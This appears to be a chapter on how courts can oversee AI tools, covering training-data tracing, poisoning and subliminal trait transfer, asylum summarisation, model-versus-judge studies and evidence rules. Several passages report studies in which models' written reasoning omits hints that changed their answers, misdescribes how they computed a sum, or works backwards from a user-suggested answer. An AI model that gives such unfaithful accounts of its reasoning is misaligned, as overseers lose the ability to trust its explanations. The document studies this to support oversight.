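Outsiders can rarely search a language model's training text, because many developers do not release it. OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. The training data for one version contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which would take about 26,000 years to read.

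The simplest check is to read a random sample. Reading 1,000 of these documents would take about 73 hours, based on their average length. If none contained a confidential court record, the overseer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the documents did, which could still be more than nine million. Sampling helps an overseer learn what typical text looks like, but it is poor at finding rare or planted material. Harvard Law School's account of a panel on AI in legal interpretation describes research in which $60 was enough to buy expired web domains and use them to insert false material into training data.

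Builders also run filters, programs that examine every document and remove unwanted ones. Suppose a dataset has 3.2 billion documents, one in 10,000 contains a confidential court record, and a filter finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would miss 16,000 confidential records and flag about 32 million harmless documents, far too many for people to check. If the builder deletes everything flagged, the model may lose ordinary legal text that resembles a confidential file.

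A search index lets an overseer look for a particular phrase. The software sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. Each step of a search can then halve the remaining positions, so finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. The index is large, and it finds only the exact wording. A search for a claimant's name can show that the data includes a document naming her, but it would miss one that uses only her initials.

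*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to trace a model's answers back to its training data. It finds the longest passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the data, then keeps the longest and most unusual of these. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance. This took 4.5 seconds per answer on average, with the index on 40 terabytes of fast disks. If a model gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, a judge might use the system to find an outdated web page containing the same sentence.

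Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer and does not show that the answer is true. The model might have produced the same sentence without that page. Small changes in wording can also disrupt the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the items in a longer piece of computer code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking its true source first. A copied judgment with new party names would probably cause the same problem.

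Influence estimates address the question of cause. They estimate how the output would change if the builder had trained the model without a particular document. The direct way to find out is to train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each document. Influence functions approximate the result:

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the document, $y$ is the output and $n$ is the number of documents. The loss $L$ is lower for text that the model considers more likely. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how the loss changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly, and $H$ describes how the gradient changes with those parameters. If $\Delta$ is positive, the output would have been less likely without the document.

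For a model with 32 billion numbers, $H$ has about a thousand billion billion entries, and the calculation needs a separate gradient for each document. Liu and colleagues consider the method effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens. Researchers can simplify $H$ and test only a shortlist of documents, but the shortlist may omit the one that mattered. Even an exact answer can mislead when many documents contain the same error. If 5,000 web pages repeat the same wrong deadline, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they caused the mistake.

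### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these methods depend on a harmful document containing something recognisable. In 2025 researchers reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy often picked up the preference.

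van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found that it varied greatly. In one case, a model's rate of naming Donald Trump as its favourite politician was 0.06% after training on ordinary number lists and 78% after training on lists from a model that favoured him. Another model showed almost no effect with any preference. For one animal, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the affected lists from ordinary ones, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

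Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they retrained all of the model's numbers, and usually when the instructions in testing differed from those in training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after retraining all of a small model's numbers, so LoRA is not essential. They also found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. When the two models were the same, 97% of the trained copies showed the preference more strongly than any comparison copy, but 14% did when the models had different designs.

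A company that adapts a language model for a court might train it on case summaries that another model wrote. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model can pass on its preferences even through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, so a lawyer who checked every summary for accuracy could still miss them. It suggests recording where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and prevents this transfer without making the trained model worse at its task. Most of these experiments used simple preferences, such as for particular animals, so it is uncertain whether a leaning towards landlords or tenants would pass in the same way. A court can still easily ask the company which model wrote its training text.

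### When the test cases are in the training text

Courts publish many of their judgments online, where developers collect training text. A model asked to predict or draft the outcome of a past case may therefore reproduce the published answer instead of deriving it from the facts, which can make the test unreliable.

Suppose a court tests a model on 200 old cases, and 120 of the judgments were in its training text. The model gets 95% of those 120 right and 60% of the other 80, so it scores 81% overall. The court should expect about 60% on next month's cases, which nobody has decided yet.

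An overseer can search an open model's training text for each judgment, but must also look for appeals, news reports and commentary that reveal the result. For a closed model, the safest test uses unpublished cases or cases decided after the builder stopped collecting text, with web search switched off. The overseer can also change a decisive fact in an old case so that the correct outcome changes. If the model still gives the original result, it may be relying on memorised text, or it may have applied the law wrongly.

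### What builders have to disclose

Good dataset documentation states who collected the data, when and why, what the outcome means, which cases the builder removed, and which faults are known. Practice varies widely. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens that anyone can examine, but when its builders compared their model with a competitor's, they noted that the composition of the competitor's data was not public.

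The EU AI Act requires documentation for high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for judges. Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the tool's purpose. Builders must also look for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. They must describe in the technical file where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned them.

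For a risk score, an overseer could learn from the file which years and places the records cover and whether "reoffending" means arrest or conviction. The stated assumptions may be the most useful part, because if the builder has written that arrests stand in for crimes, a defence lawyer can dispute that specific claim. The file would not show how many crimes went unrecorded, and a description of the cleaning might not have exposed an error like the one in ProPublica's dataset. Someone would need the data themselves to find it. The full file is also meant for regulators, so a court that wants it should require it in the contract.

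The EU has postponed these duties for court tools until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the others are ready, builders have little agreed guidance on what "sufficiently representative" means in practice.

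A separate duty covers general-purpose models, including the language models that many legal tools rely on. Since August 2025, the Act has required builders of these models to publish a summary of the training content, although builders of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the largest websites from which the builder collected text, any use of text generated by other models, and the date of the latest data. It does not require a list of documents.

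A court could learn from the summary that a large legal website was among the sources, but not whether a particular judgment was. The training data's cut-off date is more useful, because judgments published after it are suitable for testing the model. If a company has since adapted the model for legal work, it may have added newer cases, so the court also needs the cut-off date of that company's data.

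## Testing a language model that reads files or drafts decisions

Once an overseer has found test cases outside a language model's training text, she has to decide what counts as a right answer. Unlike a risk score, a summary or draft judgment has no later outcome to check it against, so she can only compare it with the file, the law, and what people decide when they read the same papers.

### Two tools and the people who check them

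In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker give a binding ruling, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs such proceedings, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it is limited to two-party construction disputes in which both parties have opted in and submit only documents.

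The model first reads and summarises the submissions. The parties check the summaries and send back corrections. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments, and this step lets them check whether the model has. The model then drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, changes the result if necessary, and signs.

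According to Aceris Law, the builders trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. A model that learns from past awards may also learn past arbitrators' mistakes, and comparing its drafts with those awards would not reveal those mistakes. In a fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) puts the savings at 35% or more in cost and 20–25% in time. Neither figure measures how often the human arbitrator has to correct a draft, which a party deciding whether to opt in would most want to know.

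The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, uses a language model for the narrower task of summarising interviews. Caseworkers interview each claimant, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Since April 2026, a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has given them a short summary of it. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Alex Norris, the minister responsible at the time, told parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before they decide (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

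In the AAA's process, the parties, who know the case best, check the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that asylum claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that it has used AI. Arbitration also requires consent, so parties who distrust the AI arbitrator can choose a human one, whereas asylum claimants have no such choice.

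However, the parties in AAA cases check only the summaries. An error in the reasoning reaches the human arbitrator in a finished draft, when the arbitrator is most likely to anchor on it.

### What the asylum pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 others worked without them in each phase. According to times the caseworkers logged themselves, those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

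Illingworth objects that the time saved is time caseworkers would have spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. But the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers read faster or read less. The Home Office could find out by asking them afterwards about a fact that is in the transcript but not in the summary.

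Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar share met the required standard. But technical specialists had read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison therefore tested the tool together with full human screening. That screening ended with the pilot, so the result gives less reassurance about using the tool without it.

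In live use, specialists check a small sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the results for April to July 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
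| Failed | 9% | 22% (45) |

Specialists rechecked 56 of the summaries that had failed or raised doubts, and 30 failed again. So at least 15% of the sample failed twice, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The Open Rights Group concludes that errors are more common in live use than in the pilot. They may be, but the two were judged by different standards. The live marking form, which Illingworth describes, includes a relevance score for whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview. A low relevance score doesn't by itself make a summary fail, though a specialist might still reject the summary as useless. In the pilot, missing information was a ground for removal. The live failure rate could therefore understate omissions, which matter most because a caseworker may notice that a false statement clashes with the transcript, but nothing in a summary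 indicates what it omits.

The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. The Open Rights Group and Illingworth estimate that there were about 70,000 cases in those four months, so specialists checked roughly three in a thousand. If each case had one summary and the sample was representative, more than 10,000 summaries had faults serious enough to fail twice. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports.

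The Home Office says that trained caseworkers decide every claim and that it regularly monitors the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It has promised to publish updated evaluations. Its defence depends on caseworkers catching the errors, which the designers made difficult by leaving out transcript page references to keep the pilot version simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source. Only 42% of the 26 people who answered the pilot's survey thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

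A tool can help a caseworker navigate a transcript without rewriting it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe software that keeps the whole document on the screen and highlights the passages it rates as important. The software can still highlight the wrong passages, but the reader can see the rest of the claimant's account.

### The same case before a model and a judge

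Anyone overseeing a model that drafts decisions also has to know what influences those decisions. Researchers test this by giving a model the vignettes from earlier experiments on people and comparing its decisions with theirs.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal came from a real war crimes prosecution at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied only in whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. A difference in rulings between two versions must therefore come from the altered details or from chance.

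Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had responded similarly, whereas judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. Only 31 judges took part, or about eight for each of the four versions, so only a large effect would show up reliably among them.

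In 2026 Posner and Saran reported a second comparison, in which GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Some of the judges also made plain mistakes of fact or law, as Posner explained in a lecture summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

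Some judges had to apply a rule, such as using the law of the place where an accident happened. Others had to apply a standard, such as using the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute, which requires weighing several links against each other. The judges followed the law more often under the rule. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the expected answer as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. The results therefore don't show that judges misread the law half the time.

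### Is sympathy an error?

GPT-4o did better than the judges if the purpose of an appeal is to decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly. A defendant's likeable character is then irrelevant, and a judge who responds to it treats defendants with legally identical cases differently.

Posner is not convinced. He asked his audience whether they would want law students, who apply rules as rigidly as the models do, to be judges. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and a judge who feels that a result is unjust may have noticed something they missed. Posner also argues that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, which omits much of what leads judges to their decisions.

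Neither argument is conclusive for every kind of decision, because the law allows for sympathy in some and not in others. A sentencing judge may usually consider youth or remorse, whereas a court deciding which country's law governs a contract has little reason to ask which party is more appealing. Judges can also apply sympathy unequally. Virginia's judges could openly defend leniency toward young offenders, but not greater leniency toward white defendants than Black ones. A useful test of any influence on a decision is whether the judge could state it in her reasons and apply it to the next person.

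A model that ignores sympathy is therefore safer for some tasks than for others. It is suited to checking whether an appeal arrived before the deadline. But if the law requires the decision-maker to allow late appeals in exceptional circumstances, applying the deadline rigidly is a legal error.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this kind of conflict between a rule and the justice of a particular case. In six experiments with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the two considerations. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when instructed to decide justly. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. The models became somewhat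 less rigid when the researchers told them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what a judge would do instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

The prompt, the builder's instructions to the model, therefore matters almost as much as the law. If one sentence in it can switch a model from applying strict law to deciding by fairness, whoever writes that sentence decides a question that judges normally answer case by case. The parties would have to see the prompt to know this had happened. The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt for its asylum summaries, and an instruction there about what to leave out could do similar damage.

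Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. This helps similar cases get the same result. But when judges disagree, their conflicting rulings show an appeal court that the rule is unclear, and less variation removes that warning.

### Answers that depend on the wording

A language model that answers one prompt consistently may still answer a slightly reworded prompt differently. The model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so two runs on the same file can differ. Builders can reduce this randomness with a setting, and the model may then give the same answer a hundred times. But it might reach the opposite conclusion if the clerk wrote "dwelling" instead of "home", and repeating the original prompt would not reveal this.

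In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), a US federal appeal court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and put the question to several chatbots. Their answers did not determine the result, and he disclosed that he had used them. Nielsen and colleagues nonetheless found his test brittle and poorly documented. They attribute these problems to the chat window, which shows one answer from one model, so users can't see how much the answers vary. Newsom did better in a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", where he collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common.

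In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) re-examined the examples that supporters of this method had published and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. They compare the method to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions. The answer might be right, but repeating the survey could easily produce a different one.

Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to language models mainly in hard cases, where judges are uncertain and the models are more likely to fail. If this hypothesis is right, a high score on routine cases may be a poor guide to how a model performs when a judge consults it.

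### Objections that better models do and don't answer

Grimmelman and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, partly because the models are unreliable. Newer models and better methods can reduce this problem. GPT-5's perfect score on choice of law reduces the worry that a model will misapply a rule it has been given. But the test covered only one legal problem, and it does not show how the model would handle a messy file with missing pages.

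They also argue that even a perfectly repeatable method can measure the wrong thing. If thousands of people gave the same estimate of the sun's temperature, an astronomer would learn about their beliefs and nothing about the sun. Similarly, a model's prediction of the next words in a sentence may not match what the people who use those words understand by them. Grimmelman and colleagues add that a persuasive opinion doesn't prove that a principled process produced it.

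Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, go further. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a model could predict accurately how ordinary people understand a word, and object even then. Take a sign that bans vehicles from a park. One method asks a model what share of the public would call a bicycle a vehicle. Another uses the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

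$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the lists for the two words, and 1 is the highest possible value. The results of both methods correlate with a survey of 2,800 English speakers.

Suppose a park bans vehicles, and "vehicle" has a similarity of 0.6 with "bicycle" and 0.4 with "stroller". Someone still has to choose the similarity score at which the ban applies, and that choice can't be determined from text, however much is available. It depends on the ban's purpose, such as protecting children or keeping the park quiet. Pruss and Allen regard this as a question of values for which a judge must be accountable. They also deny that predicting popular opinion makes a ruling democratic.

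This objection is strong against a judge who presents a model's answer as an objective fact about meaning. It is weaker against a judge who consults the model to help her think, much as she might ask a clerk, and then gives reasons that do not depend on it. It hardly applies to a tool that summarises interviews, where the main question is whether the summary is complete and accurate.

Technical progress has therefore weakened the objections about accuracy but not those about authority. The published comparisons with judges also test older models than those now on sale. GPT-4o, which appears in most of them, came out in 2024, and the other two models in Katz and Zamir's experiments date from 2025. A court that installs a newer model should not assume either that it is as rigid as those models or that it is less so. Repeating the experiments takes a few days and doesn't require access to the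 model's code.

### Do the written reasons show what caused the result?

A draft judgment, unlike a risk score, comes with reasons. If those reasons accurately described how the model reached its conclusion, a judge could check them for flaws, and opacity would be much less of a problem. Posner doubts that the reasons a model writes drive its decisions.

People can produce reasons after deciding, too. Nielsen and colleagues cite fieldwork by Liu and Li in a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges first decided the outcome and then had a language model write the justification. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, which made their errors easier to overlook. Reasons written this way could read well whichever party they supported.

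Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their working before answering. They asked each question normally, then again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. If a model that had answered B now chose C, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers then read the model's working to see whether it mentioned the hint.

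When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written working presented the new answer as the result of ordinary reasoning. The working also tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so a long and careful explanation is not a sign that the explanation is complete.

Later in 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps. The models then almost always wrote those steps down. The two results are consistent because a model that needs its written working to solve a problem tends to show how it solved it, while a simple hint can change the answer without appearing in the working.

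The influences that most worry a court are simple ones, such as a name that suggests a nationality or a prosecutor's proposed sentence. These can affect the model's answer without the model having to work anything out. A judge can therefore use the written reasons to check whether each step follows and whether the file supports it, but not to rule out that something else affected the outcome. The reasons in a draft judgment may reflect the actual cause even less than the working in these experiments does, because the model writes them for a reader, in the style of a judgment.

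### Tracing what happens inside the model

Some researchers study a language model's calculations instead of the reasons it writes. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many successive layers. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so reading the numbers directly reveals little.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its units, called features, each respond to something a person can usually recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers drew a separate diagram for each prompt, showing which features activated which others to produce the answer. They then tested the diagram by changing a feature inside the real model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

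When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is much better evidence than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the calculation and observed the effect.

The method also revealed false explanations. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In another test, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do. The features showed that the model worked backwards from that answer to find steps that would lead to it.

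A court would like to use the same method on a draft judgment to find out whether the claimant's nationality influenced the finding that she was not credible. In 2025 the method was far from able to do this. It gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a fraction of the model's calculation. A person needed several hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a 50-page asylum transcript is hundreds of times longer. The labels on the features are also people's interpretations and could be wrong.

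Tracing also requires the model's weights. If a ministry rents a closed model over the internet, neither the ministry nor the claimant's lawyer has them.

Another method takes less work, but its results are easy to misread. An expert trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a fact such as the claimant's nationality from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about the nationality. This is to be expected when the file mentions it, and doesn't show that the nationality affected the result. To test that, the expert has to alter those numbers and see whether the draft changes. A builder who offers a court any evidence about a model's internal workings should say whether it includes such an intervention, how much of the model's calculation it covers, and whether the method works on files as long as the court's own.

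For most courts, the more practical way to find out whether nationality affects the model's output is to change it in the file and run the model again.

### A test plan

The overseer should test the model with the exact prompt and settings that the court will use, on files that were not in its training text. The sample should include hard cases as well as routine ones.

She begins by running each file several times. If a model reaches a different result in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing that result at least once is only 64% in 20 runs, and reaching a 95% chance takes 59 runs. Few courts will run every file that many times, but they can do so for a selection, especially close cases. She then rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, and changes the order of the documents. Wills ran a related test on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, varying the order of the evidence in simplified criminal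 cases and asking for interim judgments along the way. A court can use the same design on its own files.

The overseer next changes a fact that should not matter, such as a name or a sympathetic detail, and leaves everything else alone. Suppose she does this in 200 files, and twelve results change against the claimant and four in the claimant's favour. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time, so the result justifies a larger test but not yet a conclusion. She also needs to run the same 200 files twice without altering anything and count how many results change, because some of the 16 changes may be ordinary variation.

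A model that always gave the same answer would pass all of these swap tests, so the overseer must also change facts that should matter and check that the result changes accordingly. For example, the overseer could move an appeal's filing date from one day before the deadline to one day after. Before each test, a lawyer should write down whether the law allows the changed fact to affect the result.

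Every citation in a draft needs checking, because invented ones have already appeared in judgments. Software can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches the source. A person then has to read the passage to see whether it supports the point, and check whether a later decision has overruled the case. References to the evidence need the same checks, which are only practical if the tool gives page numbers.

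Summaries should be tested for omissions. Before seeing the summary, a reviewer reads the transcript and lists the facts on which the claim depends. She then counts how many of them the summary contains. Testers should report both the share of facts omitted and the share of summaries missing at least one, because the second can be much larger. If a tool omits 3% of key facts and each case has ten, about 26% of summaries will lack at least one, assuming omissions are independent. Where the law allows it, claimants or their lawyers should also check some summaries, as the parties do in the AAA's process.

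The last test compares the model's decisions with those of experienced judges, who decide a set of files without seeing the model's drafts. At least two judges decide each file, so that the overseer knows how often judges agree with one another. If two judges agree in 80 of 100 files and the model agrees with the first judge in 79, the model matches that judge about as often as a colleague does. It may still favour one side more than the judges do. In the 21 files where it differs from the first judge, it might refuse 15 claims that the judge allowed and allow only six that the judge refused, while the two judges' disagreements split evenly.

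A panel should therefore review every file on which the model and the judge differed, without being told who reached which result. Its members should read the evidence and form their own view before they see any reasons, because the model's prose will probably be fluent whichever side it supports. A clerk can put both sets of reasons into the same format so that style doesn't reveal the author.

These tests measure only the model. To learn whether judges make better decisions when they work from its drafts, the court still needs a randomised trial with the same human checks that it will use afterwards. If specialists screen every draft during the trial but only three in a thousand later, the trial will not show how well the later arrangement works.

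## Ruling on a tool's output and reviewing decisions made with it

A court may have to rule on a tool's output when one side offers it as evidence, or when the losing side challenges a decision in which a judge or official used the output. In both cases, the court needs to know whether the output is reliable enough to use. When reviewing a decision, the court may also have to work out whether a person really made that decision.

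### Output that one side offers as evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used software, the software has to meet these requirements too.

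A party can avoid Rule 702's test for expert testimony by presenting a tool's output without an expert. For example, a police officer with no technical training can run a facial recognition program and testify that it identified the defendant. The officer offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The rules on authenticity do apply, but they are much easier to satisfy.

Suppose the builder's tests show that the program wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the police compare a photo with a database of a million people. On average, about 100 strangers will match. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 101 matches. An officer who testifies to "a match" may not know this, in which case cross-examining the officer would not reveal it.

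*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the gap and an attempt to close it. Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules. The committee's first draft of a new Rule 707, published in August 2025, applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*.

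The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the term covers a computer printout. Some critics also doubted that there was a problem. One witness, whose testimony is in a packet from US Courts (2026), had searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because facial recognition is not generative AI, and a match that nobody challenges may never appear in a published opinion.

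### The redraft of May 2026

In May 2026 the committee discussed several redrafts and preferred one that covers only artificial intelligence. That draft keeps the four requirements and adds two. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. It would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.

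The draft note that accompanies the rule lists matters for the judge to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works

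The note is less clear about models that nobody can explain. It recommends that judges usually find such a system's method unproven, but it allows a party to overcome this by having an expert describe the training and present validation studies showing a low error rate. Under that exception, a random forest with good local validation could be admissible even though nobody can follow its calculation. A language model's opinion about who was lying would probably fail, because researchers could not establish its error rate without knowing who had lied in comparable cases.

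The note also attributes inexplicable results to a machine that has learned to program itself. This is misleading because a model can be opaque even if its builder controlled every step of its training.

The advisory committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until it had heard from technology experts. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees it, also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. By May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026)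 already put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 would not cover most risk scores. Judges use these scores most in bail and sentencing hearings, where the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply, except for the rules on privilege. State courts and agencies have their own rules. Rule 707 would matter more for software that helps to prove guilt, such as facial recognition.

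The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes another way to close the gap, in an article whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. Some AI statements would still be admissible, as some hearsay is now. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with an AI system. Bellin's approach would easily exclude a chatbot's guess, but a judge would probably still have to assess how reliable a well-tested program is.

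Ontario's draft civil rules leave more to the judge. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and the prompts. Peter Lauwers, the judge who leads the project, says that asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with colleagues' would produce a materially different answer from asking about the employee's "lack of productivity". Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so a party could keep them private, but the judge could then refuse to admit the evidence. The redraft of Rule 707 omits prompts and should mention them too.

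### Scores with no proof of accuracy for the group

Apart from the rules of evidence, a public body may have a legal duty to use accurate information. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canadian prisons, relied on such a duty to challenge five tools that assessed psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Correctional Service of Canada had known for years that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but it kept using them without finding out whether they were.

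By law, the Correctional Service of Canada must take all reasonable steps to make the information it uses about a prisoner as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers scores from psychological and risk-assessment tools, and that the Service had breached it. Two judges disagreed because they thought the duty was to keep accurate files, not to ensure that psychological tests are valid.

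Ewert had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners, and he lost his constitutional claims. A prisoner can hardly prove this, because the proof requires the records of hundreds of other prisoners. The statutory duty helped him because it required the Service to do the research. By contrast, the court in *Loomis* allowed judges to use a score that nobody had validated in Wisconsin, if it came with a warning.

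The Supreme Court declared that the Service had broken the law, but it did not ban the tools or overturn any decision about Ewert. If the Service wanted to keep using the tools, it would have to study their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners, and it might have to change or abandon them depending on the results. A prisoner who thought a score had affected a particular decision would have to challenge that decision separately. This modest remedy makes sense when nobody knows whether the scores are too high or too low, but prisoners still bear the consequences of doubtful scores while the research continues.

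### A judgment with a case that did not exist

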